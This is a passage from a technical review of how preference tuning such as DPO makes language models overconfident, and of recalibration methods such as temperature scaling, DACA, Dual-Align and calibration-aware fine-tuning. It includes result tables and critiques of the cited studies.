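D's probability falls by less than 0.04, but A's rises by 0.11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, neither of which was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the probability of the rejected answer falls and that of the most likely other answer rises. They report that the effect on the remaining answers tends to be worse when the rejected answer was already unlikely, though this is not guaranteed.

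They also tracked the probabilities of many responses while training language models with DPO. All of these probabilities fell, including those of the preferred responses, and they fell more steeply after longer SFT. The lost probability went to responses that the model already favoured, which were not necessarily in the training data. Squeezing makes the most likely answer more probable whether it is right or wrong, so it can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

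However, DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If the two responses differ only in a letter that follows the same text, the $p_k$ terms from the two pushes cancel. The preferred letter's logit then rises by $\eta$, the rejected letter's falls by $\eta$, and the others do not change. Squeezing therefore cannot directly explain the overconfidence after DPO-Choice. It should matter more in long replies, where the two responses soon diverge and the pushes act on different contexts. Ren and Sutherland caution that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes are present.

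The severity of squeezing also depends on where the responses come from. Preference datasets often contain replies that people or other models wrote, and the model in training may assign low probabilities to both replies in a pair. Squeezing is milder with replies sampled from the model itself, because they have higher probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to a poorly regulated gradient rather than to preference optimisation as such. For "easy negatives", the gradient on the rejected response remains large even though the loss is already small.

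### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. In the notation used here, the loss for one pair is

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

A margin above the target now raises the loss, so training pulls it back. If a fraction $q$ of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest at

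$$m = \frac{2q-1}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, unanimous raters produce a margin of 5, which multiplies the reference odds by 148. An 80% preference produces a margin of 3, which multiplies the reference odds by 20. DPO would multiply them by about a million for the same 80% preference.

IPO bounds the margin between two answers, but the model can still be overconfident. If the reference model considers both answers equally likely, IPO's optimal confidence is 0.95 for an answer that 80% of raters prefer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO stays closer to the reference model than DPO does, but they compared the two only on simple decision problems with a few possible actions, and did not test how IPO affects a language model's calibration.

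### Confident errors on factual questions

The largest recent study of overconfidence after tuning is *The Alignment Paradox* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied label smoothing. They tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 questions with short factual answers, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model wrote its most probable reply, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities as its confidence. They focused particularly on confident errors (wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95).

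The table gives their results before and after tuning. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the percentage of wrong answers among those with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4 → 25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3 → 26 |
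| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3 → 11 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3 → 11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4 → 23 |

The number of confident errors can grow simply because a model is confident more often, so the last column is the better evidence. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. All five base models meet this standard and all five tuned models miss it. (The threshold is a little lower than it sounds. If a name has three tokens and the last two are certain, a probability of 0.86 for the first is enough for a geometric mean of 0.95.)

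Repeated sampling did not expose most of the confident errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more replies to each question that had produced one, and classed 68.4% of the errors as stable because the model kept giving the same wrong name. The overconfidence is therefore not just a product of averaging over tokens.

Tuning may not explain all of the change, because the prompts also differed. The base models' prompts included two solved examples, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat template and no examples. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 24 points, and lower accuracy accounts for about 10 of them. The difference in prompts may have contributed to that lower accuracy.

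The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by dataset lists the tuned models as more accurate than the base models, not less. It also lists ECEs of 0.268 and 0.215 for the tuned Qwen3 8B on the two datasets, which conflicts with the reported 0.400 for both together, because the combined ECE cannot exceed the larger of the two. Both sets of figures show a large increase in overconfidence, but its exact size is uncertain.

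### The same models without a chat template

To separate the effect of the template from that of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a plain prompt. The numbers of confident errors were:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt | Increase that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15 |
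| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral and more for the other two models. This does not support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for the vast majority of the increase, although tuning still multiplied confident errors by between 4 and 14 without the template.

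Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much smaller template effect on MMLU. The two results may be compatible, because a small shift in confidence can greatly change the number of errors above a threshold. If the confidence in a wrong answer falls from 0.96 to 0.94, the error is no longer counted, but the ECE hardly changes. The prompts also differed in more than the template. Huang and colleagues describe the plain prompt as identical to the one for base models, but the version they print has neither the instruction nor the two solved examples.

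### Confident errors from stage to stage

Huang and colleagues compare successive training stages in two families of released models. One is Zephyr, which He et al. and Nakkiran et al. had already studied. The other is Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and adds SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They do not give the ECE for these stages, but they report confident errors, as well as the entropy and the gap between the two highest logits at the first token of the reply.

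| Tülu 3 stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong (%) | First-token entropy | First-token logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 8 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Replies were about three tokens long at every stage, so length cannot explain the trend. DPO added more confident errors than any other stage, but SFT had already doubled the percentage of confident answers that were wrong. The overconfidence in this family therefore began before preference optimisation, unlike in He et al.'s measurements of Zephyr.

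At a confidence threshold of 0.95, confident errors in the Zephyr family fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The style of the replies also changed, so the fiftyfold rise does not measure DPO's effect on the answers alone. Wrong replies averaged 3 tokens in the base model, 12 or 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO. Ordinary words in a sentence have many possible alternatives, which lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At a threshold of 0.80, the base model made 1,341 confident errors and the SFT model made 1,473.

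Huang and colleagues treat first-token entropy as a measure of the model's decision that does not depend on length, but it does depend on format. A reply to a factual question can begin with a name, "The" or "It", and a model that settles on one of these openings will have lower first-token entropy even if its uncertainty about the answer is unchanged. The results across training stages therefore show that confidence rises under DPO, but they do not separate uncertainty about format from uncertainty about the answer.

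### Ten epochs of DPO

In their main training experiment, Huang and colleagues applied DPO to Mistral 7B Instruct, a model that was already overconfident, with 3,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They continued for ten epochs to see how far overconfidence would go. They also trained a second copy with a bounded margin, replacing $\beta m$ in the loss by

$$\min(\beta m,\; M_{\max})$$

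The ceiling $M_{\max}$ is at most 3.8 and lower for prompts on which the reference model's first token is uncertain. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it no longer contributes to the gradient. In the table, the implied mean confidence is again accuracy plus ECE, which assumes overconfidence at every level:

| Epoch | DPO: accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied mean confidence (%) | Bounded: accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied mean confidence (%) |
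|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 0.282 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 0.279 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 0.324 | 79.2 | 47.5 | 0.291 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 0.354 | 81.2 | 47.5 | 0.298 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 43.8 | 0.391 | 82.9 | 47.6 | 0.332 | 80.8 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 0.410 | 83.9 | 47.6 | 0.363 | 83.9 |

Under ordinary DPO, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 12.8 percentage points. About 8 points came from higher confidence and nearly 5 from lower accuracy. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 in epoch 8 and fell to 2,137 by epoch 10, even though the first-token logit gap kept growing.

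The bounded version made 35% fewer confident errors at epoch 8 and 31% fewer at epoch 10. But by the end its implied mean confidence was the same as ordinary DPO's, so its lower ECE came entirely from preserving accuracy. The ceiling is very loose. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value of 3.8 corresponds to a margin of 38, which multiplies the odds by about $3 \times 10^{16}$, whereas IPO's target for the same $\beta$ is a margin of 5. In the bounded version, the first-token logit gap barely changed, from 3.60 to 3.77, while the ECE rose by more than 8 points. A growing gap therefore cannot be the whole cause of the miscalibration.

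Other tables in the same paper give a higher starting ECE for Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.377 after one epoch instead of 0.282, although the number of confident errors is 1,630 in both places. They put the ECE before DPO at 0.357. If the higher figures are right, the ECE rose by only 5 points from the original model to epoch 10, the implied mean confidence stayed between 83% and 85%, and nearly all of the increase in ECE came from the loss of accuracy. DPO makes calibration worse on either set of figures, but confidence climbs steadily over many epochs only in the first.

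In the same tables, the ECE after one epoch was 0.389 with $\beta = 0.05$, 0.377 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.370 with $\beta = 0.2$. The formula for the optimum predicts this order, although the differences are small. With Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences instead of UltraFeedback, the ECE rose only from 0.357 to 0.362. A short run of DPO evidently adds little overconfidence to a model that is already badly overconfident.

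The effect of DPO also varies by model. A second epoch of DPO raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's confident errors from 102 to 132. For Qwen3 8B, the first-token logit gap stayed near 2.20 under DPO, and the bounded version produced about 3% more confident errors than the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3 8B's high initial entropy.

### What the theorem about margins assumes

Huang and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. They consider a preference pair about a fact the reference model does not know, so it gives both answers similar, very low probabilities. They argue that because the DPO gradient is never zero, training drives the margin to infinity. The gap between the two highest logits then also grows to infinity, and the entropy falls to zero.

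The first step is correct only if the same answer is preferred in every comparison. If raters sometimes prefer the other answer and the training data reflect this, the margin has the finite optimum derived above. The step also applies to known facts, because the form of the gradient doesn't depend on what the reference model has learned.

A larger margin between the preferred and rejected answers does not necessarily make a model more confident. The margin can grow without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, even if the preferred answer does not become likely. Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each, with A preferred and B rejected, and training moves all of B's probability equally to C and D. A still has 0.25, and C and D now have 0.375 each. The margin of A over B is infinite, but the model's confidence is only 0.375, and its two highest logits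 are equal. Ren and Sutherland observed falling probabilities for preferred responses, so this concern is not purely theoretical.

Even if the second step were repaired, the theorem would apply only to pairs in the training data. The factual test questions had almost no overlap with these pairs, so the overconfidence must have generalised from one kind of text to another, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not establish how quickly margins grow. This matters for Qwen3 8B, which had high initial entropy, like the uncertain model in the theorem, but whose logit gap did not grow uncontrollably. Huang and colleagues also cite a corollary that the ECE must rise, but the proof in the appendix section they refer to is about a decoding method. Proving that the ECE must rise would require an additional assumption, because higher confidence improves the calibration of a model that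 was underconfident.

### Studies with other measures of confidence

DPO does not raise the ECE in every study. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar et al., 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.112 after SFT, 0.101 after DPO and 0.102 after IPO. The Brier score also improves after DPO, from 0.211 to 0.198. The paper's own variant of DPO, which gives less weight to uncertain comparisons and rewards well-structured reasoning, reaches an ECE of 0.087.

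For these numbers, however, Abas and colleagues took confidence from a verifier's probabilities that individual claims in a reply were correct, and from a judge's signals where available, not from the probabilities that the trained model gave to its own answers. DPO could make replies easier for a verifier to assess and still make the model overconfident. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 52.3% after SFT to 58.7% after DPO, and higher accuracy alone was enough to lower the ECE on classification tasks in Xie and colleagues' DPO run. The study by Abas and colleagues is therefore good evidence that DPO does not harm every kind of calibration, but weak evidence about answer probabilities. It also gives no sign that IPO's bounded margin helps by this measure.

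A model's written judgement of its own answers is another kind of confidence. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems and then give each answer a verdict of pass or fail. They trained one copy with DPO to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Own errors flagged (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) |
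|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6 | 44.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6 | 46.3 | 4.3 |

Both trained versions flagged far fewer of their own errors, which is surprising for the copy trained with DPO specifically to judge answers correctly. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimisation made the model more confident in what it had written.

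But both versions also flagged fewer correct answers, so part of the change is that they wrote "fail" less often in general. The original model passed about 77% of its answers when 83% were right, so on average it passed too few. After DPO on solutions, it passed 85% and 87% were right. After DPO on verdicts, it passed 89% and only 84% were right. By this simple comparison, only the version trained on verdicts passed too many answers overall. However, the version trained on solutions had become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because 51% of the answers flagged before training were wrong, compared with 40% afterwards.

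The samples are also small. The tests used 250 to 350 problems, and the percentages of flagged errors represent 40 of 59, 21 of 47 and 19 of 41 errors. Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they come from one model and one set of grade-school mathematics problems.

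## What recalibration shows about the damage

If tuning only stretched a model's answer probabilities towards 0 and 1, dividing the logits by a single number should undo it. Temperature scaling, which Guo et al. recommended for neural networks in 2017, does this to a finished model. It changes neither the weights nor the prompt, unlike bounding the DPO margin or presenting an answer as the user's, so its successes and failures help show what tuning did to the logits.

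### One number for four logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Neither changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

The earlier question about Australia's capital had logits of 2, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose tuning multiplies them all by 2.5. In a second case, tuning also swaps the logits of Sydney and Canberra:

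| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Stretched | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stretched, then $T = 2.5$ | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Stretched and swapped | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stretched and swapped, then $T = 2.5$ | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The temperature fully repairs the first model but leaves the second with the wrong answer.

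When confidence is calculated over the option letters alone, a change in format cannot produce this stretch, because normalising removes the format factor. If the normalised letter probabilities need a temperature of 2.5 to be calibrated, tuning has changed the letters' relative probabilities, and therefore the model's uncertainty about the answer.

However, a low ECE after temperature scaling does not prove that tuning only stretched the probabilities. If the swapped model is right on 64% of such questions, its ECE is zero even though its answers differ from the base model's. A suitable temperature can even give an ECE of zero to a model that is equally confident in every answer. To check whether tuning did more, one also has to compare the two models' answers and look at a measure such as the Brier score.

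In theory, DPO could produce a pure stretch of the log-odds. At its optimum, it multiplies the reference odds between two answers by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$, where $q/(1-q)$ is the raters' odds of preferring the first answer to the second. If the raters' odds happened to equal the reference odds, the new odds would be the reference odds to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that power is 11, so a temperature of 11 would undo the change exactly. No single temperature could undo it if the raters' preferences did not follow the model's own odds.

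### Fitting a tuned model to its base model

The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise cross-entropy on questions with known answers. He et al. wanted to use only five questions per task, which is too few for this method. A model with 70% accuracy gets all five right 17% of the time. When that happens, more confidence always lowers the loss, so the fitted temperature falls towards zero.

They fitted the tuned model to its base model instead, choosing the $T$ that minimises

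$$\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned},T}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each question now contributes a whole distribution over the letters rather than one right answer. He et al. put the five questions into a prompt in all 120 possible orders and used only the model's prediction for the last one. By that point the base model has seen four solved examples and is at its best calibrated.

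The table below lists the fitted temperatures for Llama-2-Chat 70B. Its last column shows what a confidence of 0.95 on a two-option question would become at each temperature.

| Task | Temperature | 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 2.27 | 0.79 |
| LogiQA | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 | 0.72 |
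| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3.62 | 0.69 |

The temperatures differ almost threefold, but they would be about equal if tuning had multiplied all logits by one constant. The distortion therefore depends on the kind of question. Even so, a fixed temperature of 2.5, which Kadavath et al. had proposed, performed well against the other methods. The table compares the methods by their average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects, calculated from He and colleagues' figures for each subject. Kernel density estimation, one of the methods they tested, estimates how often answers with similar confidence are right.

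| Method | Average ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.4 |
| Kernel density estimation, five labelled questions | 23.2 |
| Temperature from five labelled questions | 15.0 |
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | 11.2 |
| Temperature from the base model | 9.6 |

The fixed temperature made calibration worse in 15 subjects, most of which had needed little correction. On high-school government and politics, it raised the ECE from 5.1 to 14.6 points, while the temperature from the base model raised it only to 6.6. On professional law, the fixed temperature lowered the ECE from 31.3 to 7.7 points, and the temperature from the base model lowered it to 4.8. Calibration on moral scenarios remained poor with both, at 19.3 and 17.7 points respectively.

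Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because several MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions. A perfectly calibrated model whose answers to 100 questions were spread evenly over eight bins would still show an ECE of nearly 10 points on average. An average of 9.6 points is therefore weak evidence that tuning caused miscalibration that temperature scaling cannot correct.

Fitting to the base model was the only method that improved on the uncorrected model on all seven tasks. This supports the view that a base model's uncertainty about its answers is usable and that tuning distorts it. He et al. note that the method needs a well-calibrated base model.

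### When the two models choose different answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted the temperature on unlabelled questions. They found that matching the base model's confidence on every question can make a tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. If the base model chooses A with a confidence of 0.5 and the tuned model chooses B, the 0.5 describes the base model's accuracy, not the tuned model's. Suppose the two disagree on 20% of questions, and on these the base model is right 30% of the time and the tuned model 50%. Matching the base model's confidence perfectly would then leave the tuned model underconfident by four percentage points overall.

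Disagreement can also push the temperature itself too high. Luo and colleagues state that if the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true for two options but not always for more. Differentiating the divergence shows that the best temperature is infinite only if

$$\sum_k p_{\text{base}}(k)\,z_k \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

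where $z_k$ are the tuned model's logits. Suppose these are 1, 5, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The left side is 1.1 and the right side 1.5, so the temperature goes to infinity. With tuned logits of 4, 4.2, 0 and 0 and base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the sides are 3.64 and 2.05, and the best temperature is finite. The models still disagree, but the tuned model ranks the base model's favourite a close second.

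The problem may affect the temperatures that He and colleagues fitted, because they used the same objective. With two options, every disagreement pushes the fitted temperature towards infinity. CivilComments has only two options, toxic or not, so its temperature of 3.62 could partly reflect changed answers rather than a larger stretch.

The solution of Luo and colleagues, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It does about as well as a temperature fitted with labels. These are the ECEs on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, in percentage points:

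| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Scaling all the logits by the same positive factor never changes the top answer, so tuning must have done more than that where the base and tuned models' top answers differ. But rescaling with a single temperature removes most of the measured overconfidence, so the changed answers account for little of it.

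### Damage from SFT and from DPO

Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to the successive stages of Tülu 3. On MedMCQA, they found:

| Stage | ECE before (points) | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1 | 5.4 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 6.0 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO added about ten points to the ECE, and temperature scaling removed nearly all of them. After scaling, the Brier scores, which also reflect how well confidence ranks the answers, are practically the same at every stage. DPO evidently made the model overconfident without destroying much of the information in its confidence scores, though a small gain in accuracy could have offset a small loss of ranking in the Brier score.

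Vector scaling gives each letter its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. Unlike a single temperature, either could correct a stronger preference for the letter A, for example. Fitted with labels on MedMCQA, they brought Llama 3 70B to ECEs of 3.9 and 3.8 points, no better than the 3.6 from a single temperature. The result for Qwen2.5 72B was similar. Tuning therefore seems to have added little systematic distortion between letters that affects ECE on this test.

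Temperature scaling worked less well when models judged their own answers. On TruthfulQA, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B from 29.9 to 6.2 points, but that of the 14B version only from 47.2 to 25.4. DACA evidently chose too low a temperature for the 14B model, perhaps because it used the 32B base model as the reference for every size. The 14B model's cross-entropy after scaling was 0.918, whereas an infinite temperature, which gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, would have produced 0.693. Its higher remaining ECE therefore doesn't prove that it was more damaged than the 7B model.

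### How far the base model is a guide

The reference model does not have to be the base model that the tuned model was trained from. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, using three small open base models in turn. Its ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2 points to 7.0 with Gemma 3 12B, 7.8 with Qwen2.5 7B and 8.0 with Llama 3 8B. This is useful in practice, but if an unrelated model can supply a good temperature, a successful fit does not show that the method has recovered the tuned model's original probabilities. The method may need only a rough estimate of how hard the questions are.

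Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model more directly. They feed it the tuned model's reply and measure confidence as the average probability it gives to the reply's tokens. They can also avoid running two models by training a projection from the tuned model's hidden states (its internal activations). Training this projection needs no labelled answers. *SupportCal* (2026) also uses the base model as an outside signal.

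*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that base-model confidence performed poorly compared with self-consistency (how often repeated attempts agree) in tests on five Qwen3 models and five datasets. This was to be expected for reasoning models, because a score for one finished reply leaves out the uncertainty over which reasoning the model would write.

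### Changes inside the network

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, an overlapping team (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer at which Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version begin to differ on MMLU. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations at each intermediate layer, to get a provisional distribution over the answer letters at every layer. They then measured how much the two models' distributions differed.

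On questions where the models chose the same answer, the differences were small throughout, but the tuned model finished with higher confidence, which the researchers call confidence drift. On questions where the models disagreed, the difference rose sharply at an intermediate layer, which they call process drift. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected these questions for their different final answers, but the measurement also shows that the split came late and fairly suddenly.

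Their method, Dual-Align, still produces only one temperature, but chooses it in two ways at once. For questions with little process drift, it mainly matches the final probabilities to the base model's. For the others, it mainly matches a quantity called inferential stability entropy. To compute this, one takes the logit of the chosen letter at each layer after the split, turns these logits into weights with a softmax over layers, and calculates the entropy of the weights. The ECEs on MMLU were, in percentage points:

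| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The last column matters most for the diagnosis. A temperature fitted with labels, without using intermediate layers, does at least as well as Dual-Align. Dual-Align uses those layers to find a good temperature without labels, but its correction still only scales the final logits uniformly. DACA's poor result for Gemma therefore came from choosing the wrong temperature, not from damage that no temperature could correct.

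The paper's explanation of process drift is also less secure than its results. It interprets low stability entropy as a sign that the tuned model commits early and keeps a uniformly high confidence across layers. But under the formula, uniform logits give the highest entropy. Logits of 5 at three layers give equal weights and an entropy of 1.10, while logits of 5, 10 and 20 put nearly all the weight on the last layer and give an entropy close to zero. Larger logits alone can lower the entropy, so it may be little more than another measure of how much tuning has increased them.

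An ablation for Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the measure still helps. Matching only the final probabilities left an ECE of 10.3 points, matching only the entropy left 6.1, and the weighted combination left 2.9. Finding the exact layer mattered less. In one comparison, starting three quarters of the way through the network gave 2.8 points and starting at the layer with the sharpest split gave 2.4, a difference within the variation between runs.

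### Preference collapse and the limits of calibration

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, the model's tendency, described earlier, to favour the preferred response more strongly than people do. The DPO optimum explains this tendency. It could plausibly spread from the preference data to multiple-choice questions, but their experiments measure overconfidence on those questions without tracking how it gets there.

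To analyse when a repair is possible, Xiao and colleagues imagine an examiner who places the right answers at random, with known probabilities for each letter. A model that reproduces these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless if every letter has a probability of 25%. They therefore define their target as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the calibratable regime, where they can be calibrated without losing accuracy. More accurate models are in the non-calibratable regime and must have some calibration error.

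The theorem also limits the distance from the target. If the target is 60% accurate, some model with 50% accuracy has probabilities that differ from the target's by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on the theorem's distance measure. The calibration error averaged over all options cannot exceed this distance. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a model exists, and a particular model with 50% accuracy can be much worse.

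The division into regimes depends on which corrections are allowed. Suppose a model is more accurate than the target. Replacing each of its probability distributions with the true frequencies of the correct answer letters, among questions that receive that distribution, would make it perfectly calibrated and at least as accurate. This contradicts the definition of the target, so the non-calibratable regime is empty when data are unlimited and any correction is allowed. The regime can exist only as a limit on what a given network and training method achieve. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where this threshold lies for real models.

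### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Their first repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary SFT on the answer letters of 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. It resembles the SFT after reinforcement learning that *Know When You're Wrong* proposes. A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a calibration penalty. The penalty sorts questions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin and pulls the model's confidence towards it. Xiao and colleagues tested both on 2,000 other questions from the same benchmarks. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percentage points:

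| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 19.5 (62.3) | 11.3 (62.3) | 2.4 (64.1) | 9.0 (83.4) |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 (43.4) | 6.0 (43.4) | 3.8 (44.8) | 4.7 (60.2) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 (62.1) | 6.7 (62.1) | 5.4 (66.1) | 9.9 (85.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 (63.3) | 8.0 (63.3) | 6.5 (65.1) | 9.8 (83.0) |

CFT worked mainly by lowering confidence. For Tülu 3, the implied mean confidence fell from about 82% to at most 67%, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Xiao and colleagues measured confidence over the option letters alone, so learning the reply format cannot explain the drop. Training on answers can evidently raise or lower a model's confidence in them. SFT-Choice made Llama 7B overconfident by training it on the answer letters for trivial questions, whereas CFT also trains on answer letters but corrects overconfidence by using questions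 of about the right difficulty.

The advantage over temperature scaling is less general than the table suggests. When Xiao and colleagues counted all four options instead of the top answer, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models (3.4 points against 5.8 for Tülu 3, for example). They also used one temperature for a mixture of three benchmarks. The temperatures fitted by He and colleagues were 2.27 for MMLU and 1.25 for OpenbookQA, which suggests that no single temperature suits such a mixture. This could explain why scaling left 11.3 points of top-answer error for Tülu 3, whereas Luo and colleagues reduced the error of its final version to 6.0 points on MedMCQA alone.

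On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, CFT cut the ECE of Olmo 2 from 13.3 to 2.3 points and that of Mistral from 13.2 to 4.2. Temperature scaling reduced them only to 11.6 and 9.9. But temperature scaling did better on Vicuna (2.2 points against CFT's 3.3), and the two methods were equal on Tülu 3.

RCFT is harder to assess. It raised the accuracy of Tülu 3 by 21 points on the familiar benchmarks but by only 2 on ARC-Challenge. Such a large and localised gain from 3,000 questions is surprising, and overlap between training and test questions is one possible explanation. The calibration penalty achieved little at the recommended strength. Adding it changed Tülu 3's ECE from 8.8 to 9.0 points and lowered its accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4%. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, with its ECE falling from 12.2 to 4.7 points, but its accuracy fell from 83.2% to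 60.2%. A stronger penalty lowered Tülu 3's ECE to 1.8 points but its accuracy to 43.7%, and using the penalty alone reduced the model to guessing.

CFT changed the quality of the models' chat replies little. On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares replies with those of GPT-4o, Tülu 3 won 21.4% of comparisons before CFT and 22.6% after. Mistral went from 26.0% to 26.8%, and Olmo 2 from 24.2% to 22.9%. A model can therefore lose most of its overconfidence about answer letters while keeping nearly all of the conversational ability it gained from preference optimisation.
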